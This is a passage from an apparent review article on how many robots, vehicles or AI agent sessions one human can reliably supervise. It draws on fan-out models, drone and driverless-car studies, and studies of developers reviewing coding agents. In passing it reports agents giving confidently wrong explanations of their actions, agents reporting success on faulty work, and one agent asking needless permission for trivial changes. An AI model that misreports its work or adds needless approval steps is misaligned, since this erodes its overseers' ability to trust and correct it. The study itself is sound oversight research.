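These models usually treat interaction time as the same for everyone, and they don't allow for a supervisor who gets worse at spotting rare faults as the day goes on. They also tend to assume that the robots or agents are independent. Crandall and colleagues tested their predictions on 24 people who each managed three robots. The predictions were mostly close, but in complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so people spread the robots out and ignored those that had no target nearby. Interdependence helped in that study, but it could hurt in the web shop, where a wrong assumption in one session can spoil another session's work.

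The most serious omission from the fan-out equations is whether the supervisor's judgement is correct. In the equations, an interaction is finished when the robot can carry on, and in the maze experiments, a robot counted as active if it was moving. An agent writing the wrong discount rule would therefore count as working effectively. Careless checking even increases fan-out, which would rise from 5 to 13 if the developer glanced at each session for one minute and approved everything.

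Bartolucci and Vivo go some way towards correcting this by counting the time that missed errors cost later:

attention per task = review time + chance of missing an error that returns × repair time.

Suppose that after a 3-minute review, one task in ten comes back with an error that takes 20 minutes to repair. Each task then needs an average of 5 minutes of attention, and fan-out is 3.4. If the developer cuts the review to 2 minutes and one task in four comes back, the average rises to 7 minutes and fan-out falls to 2.7, although simple fan-out, which leaves out repair time, would rise to 7. The correction works only for errors that return to the same team. If customers pay the wrong price and never complain, the developer spends no time on the mistake, so it doesn't lower the calculated fan-out.

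Their model also predicts that reviewers will check less when the queue is long. Time spent on one item delays all the others, so the most efficient response is to let more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests increase. In this model, safety was highest when agents referred only some of their actions to the reviewer, and it fell when they referred more. Both models suggest that a supervisor's accuracy depends on how many sessions they have, though neither is a study of real reviewers at work.

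There may not always be one right decision for a supervisor to make. *Oversight Has a Capacity* includes 125 agent actions that people labelled by hand for risk, and their agreement was only moderate. A team would need to decide which actions its supervisors should refuse before it could score their accuracy.

Timing and judgement both limit reliable oversight. In the earlier example, the shop can reverse a price change for ten minutes. If the developer correctly judges 90 percent of faulty changes, however many sessions are running, and reviews take no time, the share caught in time would be about 85 percent with four sessions, 81 percent with five and 73 percent with six. If the extra pressure of a fifth session reduced correct judgements to 80 percent, the share caught in time would fall to 72 percent. A team that required 80 percent would then have to stop at four sessions, even though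 the queue would look much the same.

Timing alone cannot provide that percentage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each level of risk, and tracking how long requests wait and how many seeded errors reviewers catch. It also suggests having people judge past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing their answers with what supervisors catch under their normal load. The web shop's developer could take these measurements with four sessions and again with five to learn whether the fifth only adds waiting time or also makes the developer miss more faults.

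## Experience with drones, robots and driverless cars

Robotics researchers have tested how many simulated robots a person can supervise by gradually adding more, and companies with driverless cars now have a few dozen human assistants supporting thousands of vehicles. The number of vehicles per person ranges from one to more than a hundred, largely because "supervising" a vehicle can mean anything from steering it to answering an occasional question.

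### Two, four, six or eight robots

In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people use two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. Each participant completed six eight-minute sessions. The participant gave a robot a destination, and the robot found its own way there. Before the robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a robot's video feed. The participant then sent the robot to an exit. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze when time ran out.

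People controlling two robots collected just under eight objects on average. They collected more with four robots and more again with six, but no more with eight than with six. They also left more robots behind with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six, though the gain from four robots to six was only of borderline statistical significance.

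The average times for each robot show why the gains ran out. The last two columns follow from the other three.

| Robots | Attention per visit | Working alone | Waiting | Share of time waiting | Robots not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 seconds | 22 seconds | 9 seconds | 18% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 17 seconds | 37 seconds | 27 seconds | 33% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 16 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 43% | 3.4 |
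| 8 | 16 seconds | 52 seconds | 68 seconds | 50% | 4.0 |

With eight robots, each one spent half its time waiting for the person, even though the screen showed which robots needed help. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings list four warnings that appeared beside a robot's button, including one for a robot that had reached its destination and one for a robot carrying an object with no order to leave. People who found the cities faster also tended to score higher, so the time each judgement took probably limited the whole team.

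The experiment also tested the fan-out formulas, which did badly. People did best with four to six robots. Simple fan-out gave a limit of between two and three when calculated from the two-robot sessions, and just over four from the eight-robot sessions. The version that includes waiting time gave less than two for every team size. An organisation that relied on that version, or on simple fan-out measured with only two robots, would have bought too few robots.

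### Sharing the robots with a second person

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) compared people supervising robots alone with people supervising them in pairs, most of which were married couples. The 48 participants used six remote robots to search buildings for bombs, or 14 robots to search for bombs and buried mines. Every 12 or 13 seconds, a question from a "commander" appeared in a chat window, among four or five irrelevant messages.

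People working alone with six robots used only about 3.5 of them and found an average of five bombs in 20 minutes. People working in pairs used 2.2 robots each and found about seven bombs per pair. Pairs therefore found fewer bombs per person, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sharing the 14 robots helped more clearly with the side task. Pairs answered 42 percent more of the commander's questions than people working alone, and reported less mental effort and time pressure. Three quarters of those working alone felt they had been at least somewhat unsuccessful. The pairs had a few minutes' extra practice, which may have helped a little. The result suggests that a supervisor with too many vehicles may start missing messages before the main work visibly suffers. In the web shop, the developer might still finish tickets at a good rate while missing an agent's question.

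### Why published capacities run from 1 to 12

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of several simulations. It divides the work into three levels, from lowest to highest: keeping the aircraft stable in flight, navigating, and managing the mission, which includes choosing targets and interpreting images. Automation kept the aircraft stable in every study, but the studies differed in how the person and the automation shared the other two levels.

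| Vehicles | What the person still had to do | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, basic controls | Navigate and manage the mission | 1 |
| The same drones with an autopilot, or with automatic alerts | Most of one of those two jobs | 2 |
| Drones that suggested routes and actions | Approve or correct the suggestions | 4 to 5 |
| Munitions that searched for targets together | Set high-level goals | 8 |
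| Cruise missiles already in flight | Redirect them to new targets | 12 |

A person who has to navigate a drone can't think about much else, so the highest numbers of vehicles per person come from systems that need no help with navigation. Missiles and munitions also make fast, one-way flights, so operators have little time to interact with them. Much of the range from 1 to 12 is therefore due to differences in the job, and only some of it to better support for the same job.

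The missile figure comes from Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 experiment, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles while handling other tasks. With 16, their situation awareness and three measures of their performance became significantly worse. Twelve was the largest number tested before performance clearly fell, so the real limit could have been 13 or 15.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards to studies that weren't designed for the comparison. In most of those studies, "effectively" meant that an expert observer found the performance acceptable. A stricter measure can change the result. In one model of armed drones that accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays, the best number of drones per operator was between two and four, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five.

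More automation can let one person supervise more vehicles while making their decisions worse. In one study, people became so used to approving the drones' mostly correct proposals that they attacked more things that weren't targets. The US Army's Patriot missile system used management by exception, which gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack. During the Iraq war, it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The short time to veto, confusing displays and the operators' lack of training all contributed.

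Results are mixed on whether a system should ask for a person's approval before acting or act unless the person vetoes it. Approval worked better in experiments with up to four drones and gave people better situation awareness. In other research, the veto approach, called management by exception, improved performance when people had to schedule many tasks. Approval keeps a person involved in every decision, which helps only when there aren't too many decisions to handle.

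### Commanding a hundred robots as groups

Numbers far larger than twelve are on record. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which teams tested swarms of drones and ground robots at urban training sites. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team's six field trials over four years, which led up to the question of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. By the later trials, the team was directing large swarms by setting objectives for the whole mission.

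Adams and colleagues (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the person commanding another OFFSET team's swarm in the programme's final trial. The commander chose tactics for groups of robots, such as surveying a building, rather than steering each robot. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload from five components, including mental effort, vision and speech. The estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct a swarm of about 100 robots, at least with a skilled commander and a whole team behind the technology. The study provides much less evidence about how many faults in individual robots the commander would have noticed.

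Directing robots in groups takes less time than checking each one. Looking at each of 100 robots for 10 seconds would take a person almost 17 minutes. If the robots formed ten groups, looking at each group for 10 seconds would take under two minutes.

Groups can also tolerate failures. Suppose ten robots are sent to surround a building, seven are enough to do it, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of failing. The group succeeds about 99 percent of the time, even if nobody notices which robots failed. But if the job needs all ten, the group succeeds only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

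AI agents often do the second kind of work. If ten sub-agents each change a different part of the web shop, nine correct changes don't make up for a wrong discount in the tenth. The swarm is a better model for ten sub-agents that search independently for the same bug, since one success is enough. The developer could then treat them as a single session and check only the answer.

Robots' reports may need checking even when they look normal. *Multi-Agent Autonomy*, a 2021 account of robot teams exploring underground, describes a DARPA competition that allowed each team one human supervisor. One team had planned for its robots to work almost entirely on their own and pass on their findings through a fixed process. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The robots did not flag these errors, so a person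 had to catch them. The supervisor's workload also increased substantially as the fleet grew larger and more complex.

Civil aviation has been more cautious about letting one person fly several drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for small drones, introduced in 2016, allowed each person to operate only one at a time unless they obtained a waiver. Drone light shows rely on these waivers because one pilot may be responsible for hundreds of aircraft following a programmed routine. The limit still applied in August 2025, when the FAA proposed separate rules that would let one person oversee several aircraft on highly automated flights beyond the operator's sight.

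### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Driverless taxis are the best current example of a small staff supporting a large fleet in everyday use. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. That is about 43 cars per assistant. The 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

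An assistant responds when a car sends a request, advises on that car's situation, and then becomes available to any other car in the fleet, so nobody is watching 43 cars at once. If an average ride took 20 minutes, roughly 800 cars would be carrying passengers at any moment, or 11 per assistant, and even those would mostly be driving without anyone watching them.

The staffing figures put a ceiling on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or 106 seconds per ride if they never rest. Human Progress, a website about trends in living standards, takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves. That must be true in terms of driving time. But if each exchange took 15 seconds, the same staff could answer up to seven requests per ride, so the ratio can't show whether requests are rare.

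In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-car companies how often their vehicles need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to say. They treat the figure as a trade secret. Waymo also withheld its official ratio of assistants to vehicles, so the 43 is only a calculation from its published totals.

Their replies do describe what happens while a vehicle waits for help. Aurora (2026) requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo wrote to Markey that its assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before the answer arrives. Tesla's assistants monitor a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. As a last resort, they can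 drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. A team running AI agents could similarly start no new sessions while its supervisors have a backlog. This seems more sensible than keeping to a fixed ratio of sessions to supervisors even on a bad day.

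A car that stops safely can still cause trouble for others. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state introduced licensing and required emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. A short delay that might be a minor nuisance for passengers could be much more serious for someone waiting for an ambulance.

A remote assistant can answer quickly and still be wrong. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe suggestions, but that protection failed here. The assistant had only one question to answer, so giving each assistant fewer cars might not have prevented the mistake.

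The ratio may also change quickly. Waymo's February figures covered six US cities. By August it was deploying cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), which reports that the cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. New cities could increase requests even as software updates reduce them on familiar streets. Motional, another driverless-car company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. The assistants' work had therefore shifted towards other problems, which may take more or less time to solve.

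Regulation can also determine the ratio. Human Progress reports that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and has since relaxed the rule. Neither one in three nor one in 43 measures how many cars a person can reliably oversee.

### Which cases resemble AI agents

The cases differ most in who detects a problem and what a delay costs.

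| Case | Who detects the problem | How often help is needed | What happens during a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in the maze | Mostly the system, through warnings | Every one to two minutes per robot in teams of four or more | The robot stands idle |
| Missiles | The person, with computer support | When a new target appears | The missile flies on and the chance to redirect it may pass |
| Swarm of about 100 | The commander, mainly at group level | When a group needs a new tactic | The other groups carry on |
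| Underground robots | The supervisor, for false reports | Whenever a report is wrong | The error stays in the team's findings |
| Driverless cars | Mostly the car | Undisclosed | The car continues or stops, and may block the road |

Remote assistance for driverless cars is closest to action approval, in which an AI agent asks a person before doing something like deleting a file. May Mobility's version is almost identical, since its assistants approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

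But a remote assistant can often understand a car's problem from what its cameras show at that moment. The developer in the web shop has to remember the old discount rule and what the other sessions are doing to judge a question about returning customers. That takes more than a few seconds, and it would be harder for someone new to the project.

The car companies also benefit from pooling their staff. In the earlier queue example with four sessions, the developer was busy 69 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the agents that stopped would have found the developer busy. If 70 assistants were equally busy but any of them could take any request, only about one request in 500 would have to wait, assuming that requests arrive at random. A single person with 43 agents would have no one else to take requests when busy. A company could pool its supervisors too, but only if each request came with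 enough background for whoever picked it up.

Reviewing agents' results looks more like the maze experiment, where each robot that reached an object created a small task that only the person could do, and extra robots soon added more waiting than output. That experiment's figure of four to six robots doesn't carry over to agents, because reviewing code takes much longer than finding a city on a map, and agents can run for longer than 45 seconds.

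The underground robots best match the hardest part of overseeing AI agents, which is noticing faults the agents don't report. Driverless cars request help when their software detects uncertainty, but the agent that wrote the wrong discount detected none. One assistant can handle a large fleet only if the vehicles recognise most of their own problems or someone else catches the rest. A supervisor of AI agents who answers every request within seconds could still miss every fault that didn't lead to a request.

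AI agents also have features that few of these vehicles share. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that agents are harder to supervise because their reasoning is opaque, they adapt, and they delegate work to other agents. Delegation can also shorten the time between a failure and its consequences. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently from one week to the next without a software update, so a team that found a safe number of sessions in March might need to retest that number in April.

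## What studies of people supervising AI agents have found

Since 2025, researchers have also studied people, mostly software developers, who supervise AI agents rather than vehicles. The evidence consists of interviews, logs from millions of coding sessions, and the full transcripts of one scientist's work with a team of agents. It shows reasonably well how many sessions people run and how much text the agents produce, but much less well how many mistakes people miss.

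### How many sessions people run

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers in June 2026. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight. One developer used 20 cloud sessions for a different kind of work, handing out small, isolated problems.

The developers estimated that they spent 45 percent of their coding time with several sessions running, 49 percent with one, and 6 percent without AI. They usually started another session because they had nothing to do while the first was running, not because they had decided that three was a safe number.

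These developers were enthusiasts who all worked for the same research organisation. Half were doctoral interns, and the invitation was for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions at once. Less practised developers seem to run fewer. In the later experiment by the same team, 16 developers using ordinary tools had an average of 2.3 agents running at their busiest moment.

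Developers in general probably run even fewer sessions at once. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a week of logs from 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft. The median user had two sessions that week, and nine in ten had no more than eight. Eight a week is fewer than two per working day, so most of them can't often have had three running at once. Even the busiest type of user, whom Liu and colleagues call "coders", had a median of five sessions.

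The logs probably miss some parallel work, because they cover Copilot only inside two code editors, and 13 of the 14 interviewees also ran agents from a command line. Sessions can also overlap just because people leave them open, and one in ten lasted about three hours or longer. The safest reading is that running several agents is routine for a small group of experienced developers and unusual for everyone else.

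### Personal accounts of running more

Developers disagree about what running several sessions is like. One interviewee, who ran five or six at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" and found it felt like full-time coding again. Another warned that with several features in progress, your brain would be "fried quickly". A third, who ran three sessions, felt like a quarterback and sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in one of them.

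Long and colleagues also cite some very optimistic reports. In one case study, a developer with four agents finished projects in half the time it took to do the tasks one by one. A software company reports that one of its developers completes 72 story points a day, a team's own estimate of how much work its tasks involve.

These accounts are all anecdotal. People whose experiments with ten agents went badly are less likely to write a case study, and the optimistic reports measure finished work rather than mistakes caught. A tired developer may also still be catching every mistake.

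### How long agents work alone

One input to the time-budget models, how long an agent runs before it comes back to its supervisor, can be measured from logs. Liu and colleagues measured the time from a user's message to the agent's final reply. The median was 63 seconds, but one reply in ten took more than six and a half minutes. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The average request took 4.3 minutes.

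The following session counts come from the simple fan-out formula (neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1), using these running times as neglect times. The interaction times are assumptions, and the three-minute figure comes from the web shop example.

| How long the agent runs | Fan-out with 3 minutes of attention | Fan-out with 1 minute of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 63 seconds (median in the Copilot logs) | 1.4 | 2.1 |
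| 4.3 minutes (average request in *TraceLab*) | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 6.5 minutes (exceeded by one Copilot reply in ten) | 3.2 | 7.5 |

If each request needs three minutes of attention, a person has time for between two and three sessions when requests are of average length, and for three when they are longer. That is close to the number the experienced developers ran, which suggests that the usual number of sessions may depend more on how long agents run than on any fixed limit on attention. But the match depends on the three-minute figure, which nobody measured, and someone who needs only one minute per request could fit in twice as many sessions.

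In the Copilot logs, the time between an agent's reply and the user's next message took up a median of 80 percent of the total time in sessions with more than one message. The language model's work took up 14 percent and its tools 2 percent, so agents spent about five times as long waiting for people as working.

People spent some of that gap reading the agent's work and deciding what to do next, but they may also have been in a meeting, at lunch or busy with another session, so not all of it should count as interaction time. Fan-out would be 16 ÷ 80 + 1 = 1.2 if the whole gap were interaction time, and 16 ÷ 20 + 1 = 1.8 if a quarter of it were. The logs don't record what people do away from the agent, so we can't use them to tell which figure is closer.

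In any case, these figures describe agents doing fairly short jobs and may not apply to agents that run for an hour or more.

### How much text there is to read

The earlier comparison between an agent's writing speed and a person's reading speed combines two measurements. The writing speeds, about 34 and 47 tokens a second, are the medians that Zhu and colleagues found for Codex and Claude. The reading speed comes from a review of reading research, which put the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Long and colleagues converted this to tokens by assuming that a token is about three quarters of a word:

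238 ÷ 0.75 ÷ 60 ≈ 5.3 tokens a second.

The comparison overstates the supervisor's problem. Agents write in bursts and stop while they run commands or wait for tests. The token counts also include the model's private reasoning, which a supervisor couldn't read in the saved logs because both products encrypt it there.

Zhu and colleagues' totals allow a fairer estimate. Their agents wrote 186.9 million tokens in 4,265 sessions, with an average of 9.2 requests per session:

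186.9 million ÷ (4,265 × 9.2) ≈ 4,800 tokens per request.

Claude averaged about 18 tokens a second over the 4.3 minutes that an average request took, or 3.5 times reading speed. Reasoning made up 41 percent of Codex's output. If the share was similar for Claude, about 2,800 tokens per request were visible, or 11 tokens a second, roughly twice reading speed.

A supervisor would therefore need about nine minutes to read what an agent wrote in just over four minutes. Long and colleagues cite a comparable figure published by Anthropic, that one task from a user leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Reading that many words at 238 words a minute would take about 13 minutes.

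So a person who did nothing but read could keep up with about half of one session, or about a sixth of the text from three. The real share would be lower, because code takes longer to read than non-fiction. A blogger cited by Long and colleagues estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a concentrating person reads 20 to 40. The estimate doesn't include the files and test results that agents look at as they work.

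Requests vary widely around the average. The median request in the *TraceLab* data involved two uses of a tool, such as opening a file or running a command, while one in ten involved 30 or more. A supervisor could read everything from a median request but has to choose what to skip in a long one. Long requests also leave the supervisor enough time to start another session.

### What one scientist caught

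In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message between a scientist and a team of AI agents. This gave them a record of what went wrong, which is needed to count the mistakes that people catch. The team ran three experiments, with more than 50 hours of active work in total, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays.

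The scientist set the goals, such as finding the part of a sample where tiny rods had lined up in a particular pattern. A lead agent turned those goals into tasks for four specialist agents. One operated the instrument, one analysed the X-ray images, one chose where to measure next, and one drew live plots and wrote reports. The scientist could speak to any of them directly, but the lead agent coordinated the work, so this was closer to one session with sub-agents than to five separate sessions.

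Afterwards, an AI system searched the transcripts for corrections. For each, it recorded who had introduced the error, who first caught it and who reported the repair. A link between these steps counted only if several runs of the model agreed on it. The system found 392 corrections and attributed the error to an agent in 335 of them.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
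| Lead agent's errors that the scientist caught | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |
| Specialists' errors that the scientist caught | 3 of 24 (12%) | 8 of 64 (12%) | 15 of 57 (26%) |
| All agents' errors that the scientist caught | 15 of 77 (19%) | 12 of 137 (9%) | 26 of 121 (21%) |

Over the three experiments, the scientist was the first to catch 53 of the 335 errors, or 16 percent. The agents caught the rest, often in their own work.

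The scientist had no chance to catch a mistake first if an agent corrected it within seconds, so the scientist didn't necessarily overlook the other 84 percent. The second experiment shows how misleading the percentage can be. The lead agent could hold much less text in its working context then, and had to condense it 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other experiments. The specialists corrected many of the lead agent's mistaken statements about their own programs, and caught 59 percent of its errors. The scientist's share fell at least partly because the agents were catching more.

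The percentages also leave out errors that nobody noticed. If 30 errors in the third experiment went undetected, the agents made 151 errors in total, of which the scientist and the agents together caught 80 percent and the scientist caught 17 percent instead of 21. The experiments had no deliberately planted errors, so the number of undetected errors could be close to zero or much higher than 30.

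Many of the errors were also small. About 37 percent of the corrections needed no repair, because someone had misread a result or made a wrong claim about a setting. The classification seems good enough for rough comparisons, since a human annotator agreed with it on 18 of the 21 corrections they checked, and two AI models from another company agreed on 84 and 79 percent of the full set.

The errors the scientist caught may be more useful to know about than the percentage. In the third experiment, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent checked and confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, because a specialist's program wasn't applying the setting properly. The scientist also noticed from the outputs that the agents had started measuring the wrong kind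 of structure.

Both errors resemble the wrong discount in the web shop, where every message indicates success and only the result is wrong. The scientist didn't find them by reading the log. Reading the agents' side of the transcripts, about 6.6 million tokens, would take around 350 hours. Even if half of those tokens were hidden reasoning, reading the rest would take more than three times as long as the experiments did. A web shop developer could similarly check the prices that ten returning customers would pay, instead of reading how the agent calculated them.

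The scientist made 21 of the recorded errors, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught 19 of them. A supervisor running several sessions at once may well make more of these errors.

Supervising this one team took a lot of attention. The scientist sent 820 messages, or about one every four minutes if the active time was about 50 hours. Some of the agents' questions were trivial. Luthra and colleagues mention that the agent operating the instrument was so cautious that it asked permission to change a sample's name slightly.

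Changing a running experiment also took time. The scientist asked for 23 changes to how the experiments chose or took measurements. The first measurement with the change in place came a median of 22 minutes after the request and 12 minutes after the scientist's final go-ahead. Most of the requests were new ideas rather than repairs, but a repair can involve the same kind of reprogramming. The time to correct a fault therefore includes both the time the supervisor takes to spot it and the time the agent takes to fix it. For example, if a web shop can reverse a wrong price harmlessly only within ten minutes and the repair takes 12, a developer who notices the error after three minutes is too late unless they can also stop sales.

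### How developers choose what to check

The scientist was responsible for one experiment at a time, but developers with several tasks have to decide which work to review carefully. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed decided largely by what the code was for. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because coworkers would expect an explanation of how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

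Matching the effort to the stakes is sensible, but Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe some developers who checked less when they knew less, which is harder to defend. One said that when the code used an unfamiliar library, they usually had to trust the model. Another had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it "looked legit". Even the most experienced person in a team may be no better than a beginner at spotting faults in a language they don't know well.

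One developer, when unsure, gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This can help if the agents' mistakes are independent. If each were wrong 10 percent of the time, both would then be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But a flaw in the prompt can lead both agents to make the same mistake. If the web shop's developer forgot to mention returning customers, both agents might leave them out, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Using a second agent also means reading another answer.

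Agents' explanations can also be unreliable. One developer estimated that an agent gave the wrong reasons for its actions about 10 percent of the time, but still sounded very confident. Someone who reads only the summaries of six sessions has little chance of telling which explanation is false.

The developers also differed in how carefully they set limits in advance, which matters most for management by exception. One kept updating a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives. If both ran ten agents and stepped in only after an alarm, the second would rely on whatever limits the product's designers had thought to include.

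Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how many faults any of these shortcuts let through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for one company. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people take these shortcuts, but they don't show how often the shortcuts fail or whether people take more of them as they add sessions.

### How well this fits the laboratory limits

The usual range of two to four sessions has simpler explanations than a mental limit of about four things at once. If each interaction takes three minutes, typical running times leave room for only two or three sessions. Screen space may also matter, because five of Long and colleagues' interviewees divided their main screen to see two to four sessions side by side. Others could add sessions only when a project had enough separate work to share out. People may be able to run many more sessions when the tasks are small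 and independent, as the developer with 20 sessions did, although nobody checked how many mistakes that developer missed.

Problems with memory fit the laboratory findings better. Before their experiment, Long and colleagues asked the 16 participants about their experience of running sessions in parallel. Fifteen had found it difficult to reconstruct why an agent had made its decisions, and 14 had found switching between sessions mentally taxing, while 11 had missed a change in an agent's status. People evidently have trouble both noticing events and remembering what they mean. The participants were rating past experience, though, and 15 of the 16 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced.

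The studies hardly test the findings on rare faults. In the X-ray experiments, someone made 392 corrections in about 50 hours, or roughly one every eight minutes. Errors were much more frequent than one harmful request in 400, so the results can't show whether the scientist would have become less alert if errors had been rare. None of the studies followed the same supervisor through a working day to see whether detection declined. Nor did they compare age groups, and only one of the 14 interviewed developers was 65 or older.

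### How well this fits the time-budget models

In the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the longest waits happened when people didn't notice that a drone needed help. Developers describe the same problem with agents. Ten of the 14 interviewees arranged their screens so that they could see every active session at a glance, yet turning away even briefly often meant missing an update. This supports including wait time in the models, but the developers didn't record how long their agents had been waiting, so the interviews don't provide a value for the formula.

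They also don't test the 70 percent limit on how busy a supervisor should be. The developer who was almost always answering questions from five or six agents must have been well above that limit, but it is unknown whether that developer's decisions got worse.

The evidence contradicts the assumption that sessions are independent. Fourteen of the 16 participants had seen agents make overlapping or conflicting changes. One interviewee found that when sessions worked on the same code, sorting out the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

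A small change to the fan-out formula shows how much this could matter. In the web shop example, each agent runs for 12 minutes and needs 3 minutes of attention, which gives a fan-out of 5. Suppose every other open session adds a little time to each interaction, because the developer has to check for conflicts with it. With *N* sessions and *c* extra minutes for each of the others, the developer is fully occupied when

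(*N* − 1) × (3 + *c* × (*N* − 1)) = 12.

If *c* is 15 seconds, *N* falls from 5 to 4.2, and if *c* is a minute, *N* falls to 3.3. Developers who divide the work so that agents never touch the same files are trying to keep *c* close to zero, and the developer who handed out 20 isolated problems presumably succeeded.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies varied the number of agents people supervised and counted the mistakes they caught. Long and colleagues' experiment came closest to the right setting, but it compared two sets of tools, and its participants didn't have to review the code. The interviews and logs show what people do, which may be more or less than they can do reliably. If most developers run three sessions, for example, they might catch just as many mistakes with five, or they might miss too many even with two.

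A direct test would have the same people supervise, say, one, three and six sessions, with seeded faults in the agents' work and a deadline for catching each one. It would need to be fairly large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 90 to 80 percent, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 196 faults

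at each number of sessions, assuming that the faults are independent. With 16 developers, that is 12 or 13 faults per person for each condition. If only one task in ten contained a fault, so that people didn't come to expect them, each developer would have to review more than 120 tasks at every number of sessions. Twenty-minute blocks of work like those in Long and colleagues' experiment would be far too short.

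## Interface designs and how much they help

Nobody has measured how many more faults people miss when they go from one session to three or six, but several teams have built displays meant to make supervision easier. In the time-budget models, a display that saved 45 seconds of the three minutes the web shop's developer spends on each interaction would raise simple fan-out from 5 to 6.3, whichever part of the interaction it shortened. Saving time on noticing and recalling leaves the check itself unchanged, but a developer who spends less time judging may have found a quicker way to check or may just be skimming.

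Long and colleagues designed ParallelPilot mainly for the jobs other than judging. It is a web page with a planner, an automatic log and a dashboard, and it runs beside a developer's usual tools. Sixteen developers each worked on one small project with ParallelPilot and another with GitHub Copilot alone. Half of them used ParallelPilot first. Each project had six tickets (short descriptions of a change to make) and a 20-minute limit.

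### Planning and isolating tasks

Before any agent starts, ParallelPilot's language model analyses the tickets and the code and maps how the tasks depend on each other. In Long and colleagues' example, two tickets change the same file, so the plan gives them to one session, which does them in turn. Another session writes its tests only after the feature they cover exists. The developer can edit the plan or ask whether a fourth session would help. In the example it wouldn't, because the remaining tasks have to wait for others to finish.

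On a seven-point scale, the developers rated their understanding of the dependencies at 3.44 without the tool and 5.50 with it, and the clarity of their plans at 3.63 without it and 5.00 with it. They also reported less overlap between agents with the tool, but this difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. Six of the eight developers who started with ParallelPilot said they later used what they had learned when working without it, for example by asking which tasks shared a file. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a habit that anyone can learn.

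Good planning may also leave fewer faults to catch. Long and colleagues cite a study in which tools that were better at finding dependencies improved the pass rate by 14 percent and finished in less than half the time. In the web shop, a planner might show that someone has to settle the discount rule before the test session starts.

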